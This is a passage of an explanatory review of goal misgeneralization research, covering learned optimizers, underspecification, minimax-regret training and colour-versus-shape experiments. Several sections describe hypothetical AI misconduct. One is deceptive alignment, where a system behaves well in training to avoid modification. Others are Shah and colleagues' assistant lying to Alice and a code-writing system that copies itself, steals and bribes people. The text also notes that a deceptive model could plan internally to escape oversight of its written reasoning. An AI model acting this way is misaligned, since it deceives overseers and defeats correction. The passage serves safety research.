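| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm in a network of the same design. The network stores its plan quite directly. A high value at some square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they wiped what the 59 channels like this, called path channels, had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path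 channels.

They could also see in the weights how a plan develops. One set of weights extends a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can grow. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this understanding to get the network, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, to solve a level of 40 by 40 by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. Four other networks they trained separately had the same kinds of channels and weights.

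This is search in any ordinary sense, since the network develops alternatives, drops some and keeps others. It is less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. Some channels mark the targets, and routes extend backward from them, but neither study found a place where the network scores whole plans. Its bias toward some routes over others seems to be spread across its weights. For instance, the weights that continue a route in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, so routes turn mainly when they can't go straight on. On a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues, who require an explicitly represented objective, the network is a borderline learned optimizer.

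Gradient descent can therefore produce an inner search, at least in a puzzle with few shortcuts, which is where the essay on compute budgets allowed for one. The network's design also helped, because it has memory and extra rounds of computation, and the layout of its activity matches the board. However, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard image-recognition design that makes one pass through its layers, and they cite work by Jenner and colleagues on look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The Keys and Chests agent's lack of memory is therefore slightly weaker evidence that it wasn't searching. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

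Neither Sokoban study was about goal misgeneralization. Bush and colleagues found that the network adapted its plans to levels with extra boxes and with walls that appeared and disappeared, but its goal was never ambiguous. The network that misgeneralized may not search, and nobody has tested whether the networks that search would misgeneralize. One test would be to train a Sokoban agent on levels where every target is in the same corner, then move the targets and see whether the agent still builds its routes backward from that corner.

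The evidence that language models search is weaker. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies in which a model settled on a later part of its output before writing the words that led up to it. This is a kind of planning, but search also requires alternatives and a way to rank them. In their own grid experiment, where the goal came from the prompt, probes rarely recovered the model's next five moves, whereas the Sokoban probes usually recovered a connected route.

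### Does serious harm need search?

The best argument that the severe failures need search is that search helps a network handle new situations, which a system acting in the real world will constantly meet. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network that searches can adapt its actions to a new situation at once, while one that relies on heuristics improves only when someone retrains it. People are an example. Evolution produced brains that plan, which suggests that heuristics alone would not have worked as well for our ancestors.

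*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* answers that evolution had to pass everything through a small genome, which favours compact methods such as search, and that gradient descent has no such bottleneck. Its author also suspects that people owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them build up knowledge, than to individual planning. The author thinks AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft well, very likely doesn't search through many possibilities before it acts. This is a plausible guess rather than a finding about AlphaStar's internals.

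The answer also depends on what counts as "serious harm". The damage a system can do depends on what it controls as well as how clever it is. A lander that follows three rules and steers towards red could kill its crew. A little social skill can also do harm. Shah and colleagues extend their story of the scheduling assistant that keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic. When Alice says she would rather not get sick, it tells her that vaccinated people can't get COVID. A system could produce that lie by searching for whatever will change her mind, or because it had learned that reassuring replies tend to be followed by a booking.

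Search is much more likely to be necessary for harm that continues despite opposition. In another story from Shah and colleagues, a company trains an AI system to write changes to software, and programmers click "merge" to accept the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge". At first it does this best by writing useful code. Later, the system copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, though they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Training never rewarded the theft or the bribes, which are useful only because of what they make possible later. Search would easily explain that sequence of actions, and it is hard to see how reflexes could produce it.

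The weaker claim therefore seems to hold for failures that people try to stop, but not for serious failures in general. Even if developers could prevent inner search, they would still have to worry about a simple policy with the wrong goal and too much power.

### The deceptive model

Deception is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that underspecification explains all goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues compare two very knowledgeable systems, A1 and A2. A1 performs the task as its designers intended. A2 has some other goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it misbehaves, so it behaves well for as long as it has to. The two systems behave identically in training.

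In one way this is underspecification again, because both systems fit the data, but the remedy is different. In CoinRun, the obvious way to separate "reach the coin" from "go right" is to move the coin in some of the training levels. A similar change wouldn't separate A2 from the other system, because A2 would behave well on the new levels too. To tell them apart, designers would need a situation in which A2 expects to get away with misbehaving, and they can't easily create one while keeping the ability to correct the system.

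A2 has to contain more than a proxy goal. Hubinger and colleagues, who call this "deceptive alignment", list three conditions:

1. The system's objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. It has some model of the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

They illustrate the conditions with a robot on a 3 by 3 grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. It has two training episodes, then three more in which its parameters stay fixed. If it goes to B during training, gradient descent changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times. When every episode counts equally,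 going to A during training lets the robot reach B more often if there is more than one episode after training. If its objective covered only the current episode, it would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

These conditions are hard to meet. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage an objective that lasts across parameter changes, and suggest that the most likely case is a task in which actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. The second condition seems easier to meet. A system that forecasts technology shares, for example, might read about current AI and work out how developers train systems like itself. The Sokoban networks don't come close to meeting any of these conditions, since their plans, as far as anyone has found, stop at the end of the puzzle.

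A system could in principle behave like A2 without searching, because the single rule "go to A if this looks like training, otherwise go to B" gives the same behaviour on the grid. But nothing in training rewarded going to B, which is just one of many things a network might do outside training. Unless someone put the rule there deliberately, its second half would be a coincidence. A planner, by contrast, can derive both halves from its goal and its knowledge of the situation. Search is therefore the best explanation of why deception would arise unprompted, though it isn't logically necessary for deception.

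Search would also change the effect of further training. Once a system behaves well only to avoid modification, its behaviour in training no longer depends on its real objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the objective to "crystallize", since training puts little pressure on it to change. Training can still correct an ordinary proxy goal, because the agent loses reward when the proxy fails. The CoinRun agent, for example, loses reward as soon as it meets a level with the coin in the middle.

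Shah and colleagues note that a system like A2 has no reason to deceive anyone unless it "knows" that its actions are unwanted, so researchers could also look for that knowledge inside it and penalize models that have it and act badly anyway. They add that training against such a test might produce a model that deceives the test as well. Both papers reason about hypothetical systems, so they support the claim that A2 would need something like planning but give little evidence of how likely training is to produce it.

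### Planning in visible reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose such a model has to fix a faulty program. It lists three changes, predicts the effect of each, and chooses the one most likely to pass the tests. Is it a learned optimizer?

A language model that compares options in written reasoning counts as a learned optimizer if the system includes the text. A single pass through the network produces one token, usually a word or part of a word, and need not involve any search. But the network reads the text again at every later pass, and the candidates, the comparison and the objective are all written there. Nobody programmed the comparison for this task. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that Bush and colleagues mention, learned to correct itself in its reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. The text carries information from one pass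 to the next, as memory does in a recurrent network, and Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour search.

Written reasoning weakens the argument from a fixed compute budget. A single pass may be limited to fifty sequential steps, but a model that writes a thousand tokens before it acts makes a thousand passes, each of which can build on the earlier ones. Search then takes much less compute away from the rest of the policy. Whether training rewards long reasoning could therefore matter more than whether it favours search within a single pass.

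A model can be a learned optimizer without its goal having misgeneralized. The objective in its text often comes from the user's request. But if training has taught the model to interpret "make the program work" as "make the tests pass", its search may work perfectly and still have the wrong objective. The fault is then in how the model arrived at that objective, as with the rover whose route planner received the coordinates of a red crater.

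The written plan may also not be what determines the model's behaviour. The Sokoban experiments suggest checking this by editing the plan and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If someone rewrites the reasoning to favour a different repair and the model still makes the original one, it made the choice elsewhere. This would matter a lot in practice for a system like A2, because if it could plan its deception only in the text, anyone who read the text could catch it. To hide the plan, it would have to plan internally, where search must share a limited number of steps with other computation.

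## Underspecification: when training data fit more than one goal

Underspecification can affect a network whether it plans or follows rules of thumb, because both kinds acquire their objectives in training. If the training data fit several goals equally well, a network can get a high training score without learning the intended one. This explanation is easier to test than the one based on learned optimizers, because researchers can change the training data and see whether the agent's goal changes.

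### Equal scores in training

Shah and colleagues start from the standard picture of machine learning. The developers want a function *f*\* that gives the right output for every input, such as the right move for every CoinRun screen. They can't write it down, so they choose a family of functions *f*(*θ*), one for each setting *θ* of a network's parameters, and a score *s* that measures how well a function does on a set of data. Training looks for a *θ* that scores well on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, both have a high score

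*s*(*f*(*θ*), training data)

but give different outputs on later data.

The score depends only on the outputs a network gives on the training data, not on what it would do elsewhere or how it computes its outputs. *θ*₁ could be a planner and *θ*₂ a set of reflexes, or the reverse. The feedback can therefore be correct every time without distinguishing between the two.

A deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so developers may have to supply extra information to choose between them. These patterns might concern how an agent jumps or what it jumps for, so underspecification is not specific to goals. Langosco and colleagues credit the general concept to D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

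A similar problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues borrow Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two reasons why this can fail. The first, which is harmless, is that doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour best, so nobody can infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour. The second is that two reward functions may call for different behaviour only in situations the observer hasn't seen. Goal misgeneralization can arise in this second way.

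The comparison is inexact because nobody had to infer the reward function in CoinRun, but every reward used to train the network fit both goals.

### Alice's flights

We can work out every goal that fits the training data for the imaginary assistant that books Alice's flights. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of cost, stops and night flying (1 for yes, 0 for no). Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, and the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The two training choices below come from Shah and colleagues, but we made up the test choice.

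| Choice | Flight (cost, stops, night) | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (7, 0, 1) | **−10** | **9** |
| | (4, 1, 1) | −12 | 1 |
| | (8, 1, 0) | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | (8, 0, 1) | **−11** | **10** |
| | (5, 1, 1) | −13 | 2 |
| | (7, 1, 0) | −12 | 2 |
| Test (invented) | (4, 0, 0) | **−4** | 4 |
| | (9, 0, 1) | −12 | **11** |

The highest score in each choice is in bold. In each training choice, both sets of weights give the same flight the highest score, so the assistant predicts Alice's choices perfectly. In the test choice, she would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight.

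Call the weights *c*, *s* and *n*, for cost, stops and night. Each flight that Alice turned down gives an inequality, and the four inequalities reduce to three:

*s* ≤ 3*c*, *s* ≤ *n* − *c* and *s* ≤ *n* + *c*

If *s* is −5, then *c* can be anything from about −1.67 upwards, and *n* anything from |*c*| − 5 upwards. The data therefore don't show whether Alice likes or dislikes either high prices or night flights. The weights 0, −5 and 0, which describe someone who cares only about stops, also fit, because Alice took the only non-stop flight both times.

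One more example would help only partly. If the assistant had seen Alice take the cheap flight in the test choice, it would have a fourth inequality, *n* ≤ −5*c*. This rules out the weights it learned, but not −1, −5 and 4, which describe someone who dislikes high prices but enjoys flying at night. A situation that distinguishes the intended goal from one proxy may not distinguish it from another.

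Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep all the functions that fit its data and ask a person whenever those functions give different answers. The assistant would then have asked Alice about the test choice. But if it acted only when all the functions gave the same answer, it would have to ask her about *every* choice between two non-stop flights that differ in price or time of day, because some weights that fit the data would rank one flight higher and some the other. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may be too conservative. The alternative is to average over the functions, but the result then depends heavily on how plausible the designers considered each one beforehand.

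The assistant's built-in search works correctly with whatever weights it has. The mistake comes entirely from the weights, which are wrong because two choices were too few to determine them.

### Two prerequisites

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that have to hold before an agent's goal can misgeneralize:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities.
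2. Some proxy is correlated with the intended objective in training, but much less correlated with it, or even opposed to it, in the new environment.

Without the first condition, agents tend to memorize moves, which causes a capability failure. The argument for the second condition is that the agent got a high reward in training, so the objective it appears to pursue must have correlated with reward there. If that objective also correlated with reward in the new environment, the agent would do well there too.

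The conditions are not sufficient, because an agent in such an environment may still learn the intended objective. They are also very easy to meet, since almost every practical task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. If the two conditions were enough, we should expect nearly every capable system to pursue the wrong goal as soon as it encountered a new situation. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their framework doesn't predict which of the two goals training will produce. That depends mostly on inductive bias.

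The second condition requires only a correlation, not a perfect fit. In the training mazes of Keys and Chests, collecting keys didn't earn exactly the same reward as opening chests, but the two were correlated closely enough that the agent learned to hoard keys. How close a proxy has to be is partly an empirical question.

### Changing the levels

If ambiguity in the training levels made the CoinRun agent run past the coin, adding levels that remove the ambiguity should correct this behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the proportion of training levels in which the coin was randomly placed. They then measured how often each agent missed the coin and reached the end in test levels where the coin was always randomly placed. Agents did this far less often when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins (2,000 levels in a training set of the usual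 100,000), and higher proportions helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a coin out of place missed it slightly less often than agents missed the invisible one. These agents mostly ran past the coin, but they may not have ignored it completely.

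In their replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within a range that ended at the right-hand edge of the level, and widened the range from one agent to the next. An agent trained with the coin in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The training data for that agent were still ambiguous, because "go to the last fifth of the level, then get the coin" fits all its training levels as well as "get the coin" does. Yet the agent behaved as its designers intended when the coin was near the start. Underspecification was therefore not enough to produce the wrong goal here, even though an agent with the same network did learn a wrong goal when the coin never moved.

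The replication also shows that more training levels can't make up for a lack of the right kind of variety. Shah and colleagues drew on nearly 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, but the coin was always at the end, and their agent still learned to go to the end. The extra levels varied the obstacles, which the agent could already handle, but not the coin's position.

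The results from the maze game are less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

One possible reason a small change worked in CoinRun but not in the maze is that an agent can lose more reward by following the proxy in CoinRun. In the maze, an agent that heads for the corner first and then turns to cheese a few squares away loses only a little time. The training algorithm discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour would reduce the value of the cheese by about 1%. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end of a level may get nothing if the coin is near the start. This wouldn't explain why Shah and colleagues' agent learned so much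 from coins in the last fifth of the level, though, and the games differ in other ways.

In Monster Gridworld, the agent's goal depended on the length of its training episodes. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. For each episode length (25, 100 and 200 steps), Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, set aside the best and worst, and ran the rest for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields, while those trained on 100 or 200 steps collected them only about as often as an agent moving at random would.

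Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the short episodes, from "prefer shields only when there are monsters" to "always prefer shields". The agents trained on 25-step episodes ended up somewhere in between, since they ate some apples late in the test.

Their training data also contained enough information to identify the right goal. The agents got points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield, so a person reading a record of the rewards could have worked out that shields have no value in themselves. But gradient descent adjusts a network according to how well it scores, and a general preference for shields scored well because monsters were nearly always present. Underspecification in this sense depends on which policies score well, so more information helps only if it affects the score.

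In all these experiments, the agents' goals changed when researchers changed what the agents encountered in training but kept the network design and learning algorithm the same. A supporter of the learned-optimizer account could reply that each network contains a search, and that the data determine only the search's objective. Nobody looked inside these agents to check. But a supporter who makes this reply accepts that ambiguous data explain why the objective was wrong.

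These experiments show less about how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. As future work, they suggest estimating how often it follows when a feature that was fixed in training changes later.

### A small proportion of distinguishing levels

A single level with the coin in the middle technically removes the ambiguity in CoinRun, because "reach the coin" then scores higher than "reach the end". But one such level in 100,000 would have almost no effect on the average score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines what happens when training includes some of these levels, but not many.

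Its formal setting is a space of levels and a policy *π* whose input identifies the current level. Let *V*(*π*, *ℓ*) be *π*'s average reward on level *ℓ* under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing by a margin *C* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible *V* by more than *C*. As before, a proportion *α* of the training levels and a larger proportion *β* of the later levels are distinguishing.

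Standard training is meant to maximize the average of *V* over a fixed mix of levels. Since training time is limited, the paper assumes that training stops at some policy whose average is within *ε* of the best possible. The first theorem is that if *α* ≤ *ε*, training could stop at a policy that is best for the *proxy* on every later level, but whose average *V* on those levels is more than *βC* below the best possible.

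The proof constructs such a policy. It acts optimally for the proxy on every level, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that is bad for the intended goal. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most *α*, which is within the tolerance *ε*. In deployment it loses more than *C* on a proportion *β* of the levels.

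For example, suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average. The proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training could stop at that policy. If 90% of the later levels are distinguishing by a margin of 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.45 on average.

The theorem also covers perfect training. If *α* and *ε* are both zero, the proxy policy gets exactly the maximum score, as in the original CoinRun case. If *α* is above zero, the intended goal scores higher, but by too little to guarantee that training will find it. Whether two goals fit the data "equally well" then depends on both the data and how thorough the training is. It seems better to use the looser condition from Shah and colleagues, which requires only that both settings perform well. Under a stricter condition, data with *α* above zero might not count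 as underspecified, and goal misgeneralization would then not require underspecification.

More thorough training helps, in principle. A policy that loses more than *C* on every distinguishing level loses more than *αC* on average in training, so it can't be within *ε* of the best if *ε* is *αC* or less. In the example, training would have to get within 0.005 of the best possible average to rule that policy out. Even then, a policy that pursued the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels might meet that threshold.

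The paper says that it addresses the possibility of goal misgeneralization and doesn't model inductive bias, so the theorem doesn't predict that training will stop at the proxy policy.

### Training against an adversary

The remedy that the paper proposes is to change which levels the agent trains on, according to what it currently does badly. Define the regret of a policy on a level as the reward it misses there:

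*G*(*π*, *ℓ*) = (largest *V*(*π*′, *ℓ*) over all policies *π*′) − *V*(*π*, *ℓ*)

In minimax expected regret, an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the policy's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that makes this maximum as low as possible. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps putting the cheese elsewhere until the mouse goes for the cheese.

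The second theorem is that any policy within *ε* of the minimax optimum is also within *ε* of the best possible average on *any* mix of levels from the space. The reason is fairly simple. A policy that sees which level it is in can, in principle, act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest achievable value of the highest regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that has a regret of at most *ε* on the worst mix, and therefore on every other mix too. (If the policy can't see everything about the level, there is a similar but weaker bound.)

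This guarantee is much stronger than the one standard training offers, but it requires that the adversary can produce the levels the agent will later meet and that the reward is correct in them. The adversary also has to find the worst levels, though a nearly perfect adversary still gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The theorem isn't specific to goals, because a policy that does almost as well as possible on every mix of levels can't fail through incompetence or through a wrong proxy. In effect, the theorem removes the distribution shift by bringing every possible level into training. It doesn't help with kinds of situations that developers can't foresee, such as the pandemic in Shah and colleagues' story about restaurants.

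Using regret rather than reward also matters, because an adversary that looked for the levels with the lowest reward could choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Every policy does equally badly there, so the agent would learn nothing about what to pursue. The paper shows that training against such an adversary can still lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low maximum reward.

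The experiments used three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each, the researchers varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in tenfold steps, with 0 and 100% for comparison. They then measured the agents' reward on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what proportion of distinguishing levels standard training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

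| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Proportion needed by standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left-hand corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach a dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these proportions, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they hadn't just failed to learn. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun therefore isn't enough in general. Much longer standard training made agents only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, the only game for which the paper reports this comparison.

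The researchers used two existing methods for minimax regret. One stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods avoided goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, and some versions did so with a smaller share. The methods usually worked as the theory suggests, by picking distinguishing levels much more often than they appeared in that mix.

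Neither method is the ideal adversary of the theorem, and both failed in some conditions. Computing regret requires the best possible reward on a level, which the practical version estimates from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In Keys and Chests, chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high reward in them by luck. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training.

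When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL did very well in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. ACCEL amplifies evidence against the proxy, so if no levels distinguished the two goals, it could succeed only if its edits created some that did.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the same idea into a general definition and a lemma. They study honesty, and how to train a system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, and every label in the training data is right. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when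 the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

They represent the environment as a causal model, whose variables may follow different distributions. Let *S* be the set of distributions used in training, *U* the training objective and *U*′ another objective. The training environment is ambiguous between *U* and *U*′ if the two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution in *S*. *U*′ "substantially diverges" from *U* if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for *U*′ does very badly on *U*.

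Lemma 1 makes two assumptions. Training may output any agent that acts optimally for *U* under all the distributions in *S*, and the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *U*′. The lemma concludes that training may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes under a new distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine an agent that acts optimally for *U*′ under every distribution, including the new ones.
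2. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for *U* throughout *S*. It is therefore one of the agents that training may output.
3. Under the distribution where the objectives diverge, it does very badly on *U* while still doing as well as possible on *U*′.

The lemma shows only that the failure *may* happen, and this "may" comes directly from the same word in the assumption about training. Friedl and colleagues label the lemma "Impossibility", but it rules out only a guarantee of the intended goal. They define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. On that definition, a developer who doesn't understand the biases of a training process can't rule out the wrong goal, even if the process would in fact never produce it.

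The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a training process that scores only behaviour can still have a strong bias towards one of the agents that score equally well. Such a process isn't indifferent, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Shah and colleagues' agent that learned to collect coins anywhere shows that such a bias can occur in practice, at least in one game.

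Another theorem in the paper shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, *every* agent that performs optimally will be dishonest and give the answers the evaluator expects. But here the feedback is wrong, so this is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization. With correct feedback, the paper shows only that an optimal agent may be dishonest.

The definition of ambiguity is also too strict to fit all the experiments. It fits the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, where the same policies are best for reaching either the coin or the end of the level, but not Keys and Chests, where an agent that cared only about keys would have no reason to open a chest. The lemma would still hold under a somewhat looser definition, because its proof relies only on every policy that is optimal for *U*′ in training also being optimal for *U*, not the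 converse. Even then, the lemma wouldn't cover proxies that score slightly less than the maximum, which the theorem about standard training does cover.

Neither result involves search or a learned optimizer, and Friedl and colleagues say theirs also applies to systems that aren't agents in the usual sense. Both results support the view that goal misgeneralization can follow from underspecification whatever the network does internally, but neither establishes how often it will. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained from different random starting points consistently learned the same proxy. If chance alone had decided between two goals that fit the training data equally well, some of those agents should have gone for the coin.

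## Inductive bias: which of the fitting goals is learned

In CoinRun, agents consistently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. In other experiments, agents that differed only in their random starting point ended up with different goals. An account of inductive bias has to explain both results.

### No free lunch

Every learner needs an inductive bias, because data alone never settle what to do in a new case. No-free-lunch theorems make this precise, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose a function has *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for *m* of the inputs. Each of the other inputs could still have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any one unseen input, exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions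 give each possible output, so the data support every output equally.

In their example, inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, because *f*(*x*) = *x* fits. But so does

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

if we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder, and this function gives 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers.

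Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed function and survives the day if its function returns that day's number unchanged. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function is right for those three. The survivors do better than chance on a new number on the fourth day only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

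A CoinRun policy is also a function, from screens to moves, and a level with the coin in the middle is an unseen input. But nearly all the functions that fit the training levels would make arbitrary moves on *any* new level, so the counting argument alone can't explain why the agent jumps over gaps on levels it has never seen. Its training already had a strong and mostly helpful bias. For a goal to misgeneralize, that bias has to lead the agent to play new levels competently while pursuing the wrong goal. Designers can't solve the problem by removing the bias, because the agent would then lose its ability to play new levels.

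### Simpler features and denser rewards

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy can be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features. In CoinRun, "go right" means much the same thing on every screen, while "get the coin" requires the network to recognize the coin and locate it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a simplicity bias in deep learning that leads networks to exploit features that happen to be correlated in the training data, which frees capacity for other things. The same bias favours general mechanisms, such as an internal model of the world, that usually improve generalization. As well as failures, it could explain why Shah and colleagues' agent successfully learned to collect coins anywhere, since "get the coin" was a shorter rule than "go to the last fifth, then get the coin".

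"Simple" has no fixed meaning. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for any preference among hypotheses, we can construct a code that gives the preferred ones the shortest descriptions. They call simplicity "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". They propose favouring hypotheses that are easy to reach from the information a learner already has, which makes simplicity relative to the learner. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asks whether training contains an implicit Occam's razor that selects simple goals. Answering this requires deciding beforehand how to measure a goal's simplicity for a particular network. Human intuition doesn't settle which goal is simpler, since a person finds "the coin" about as simple as "the right-hand side".

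A proxy can also be easier to learn because it is denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest takes a key, so an agent still moving at random picks up keys more often than it opens chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason their agent learned to hoard keys. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who observed in 2010 that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the *true* reward if it trains on a proxy.

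The density explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Keys were also the scarcer item in training, and an agent that picked up every key it came across would have done well for that reason alone.

A strong enough inductive bias seems able to make an agent learn one goal even when another would earn slightly more reward. The maze agents went on using the corner as a proxy even when the cheese was only somewhere near it.

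### Yellow gems and red lines

In CoinRun, the agent could rely on a position or an object. Langosco and colleagues designed a second maze game in which the agent had to rely on color or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but it is what they intended if they wanted it to find yellow things.

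This may be because colour is there in the pixels, while a network has to learn to detect shape. To find out, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

The researchers first found a flaw in the original game. It draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking completely erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. So in many of the original tests, the agent may have had no red line to choose. They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents on the same task and change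 only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and its training levels.

Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one, and both work perfectly in training. On a black background, the choice of grid has these consequences:

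| Grid the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are visible, and the line looks exactly like the training target | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible, and the line looks exactly like the training target |

An agent that relied on the green grid would seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it used the same rule in both.

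Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this account on 100 agents trained with black backgrounds. About half preferred a green line to a red one, as we would expect if the choice of grid were arbitrary. If the account is right, the agents that most strongly preferred the green line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated (*R*² = 0.56), but less strongly than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

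Another prediction failed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a *red* line on black, which is visible in only one grid. They expected no goal misgeneralization, since there was no longer a choice of grid. But given a yellow line, which looks just like the training target in the red grid, and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between them. The researchers say they can't explain this. One guess is that the green in the yellow line might make some agents avoid it, since in a related test the researchers suspected that such agents treat green and blue lines as walls.

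The seed also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when it had to choose between two lines that were each visible in only one grid. Someone who trains a single agent can't rule out such an exception by examining a few others trained the same way.

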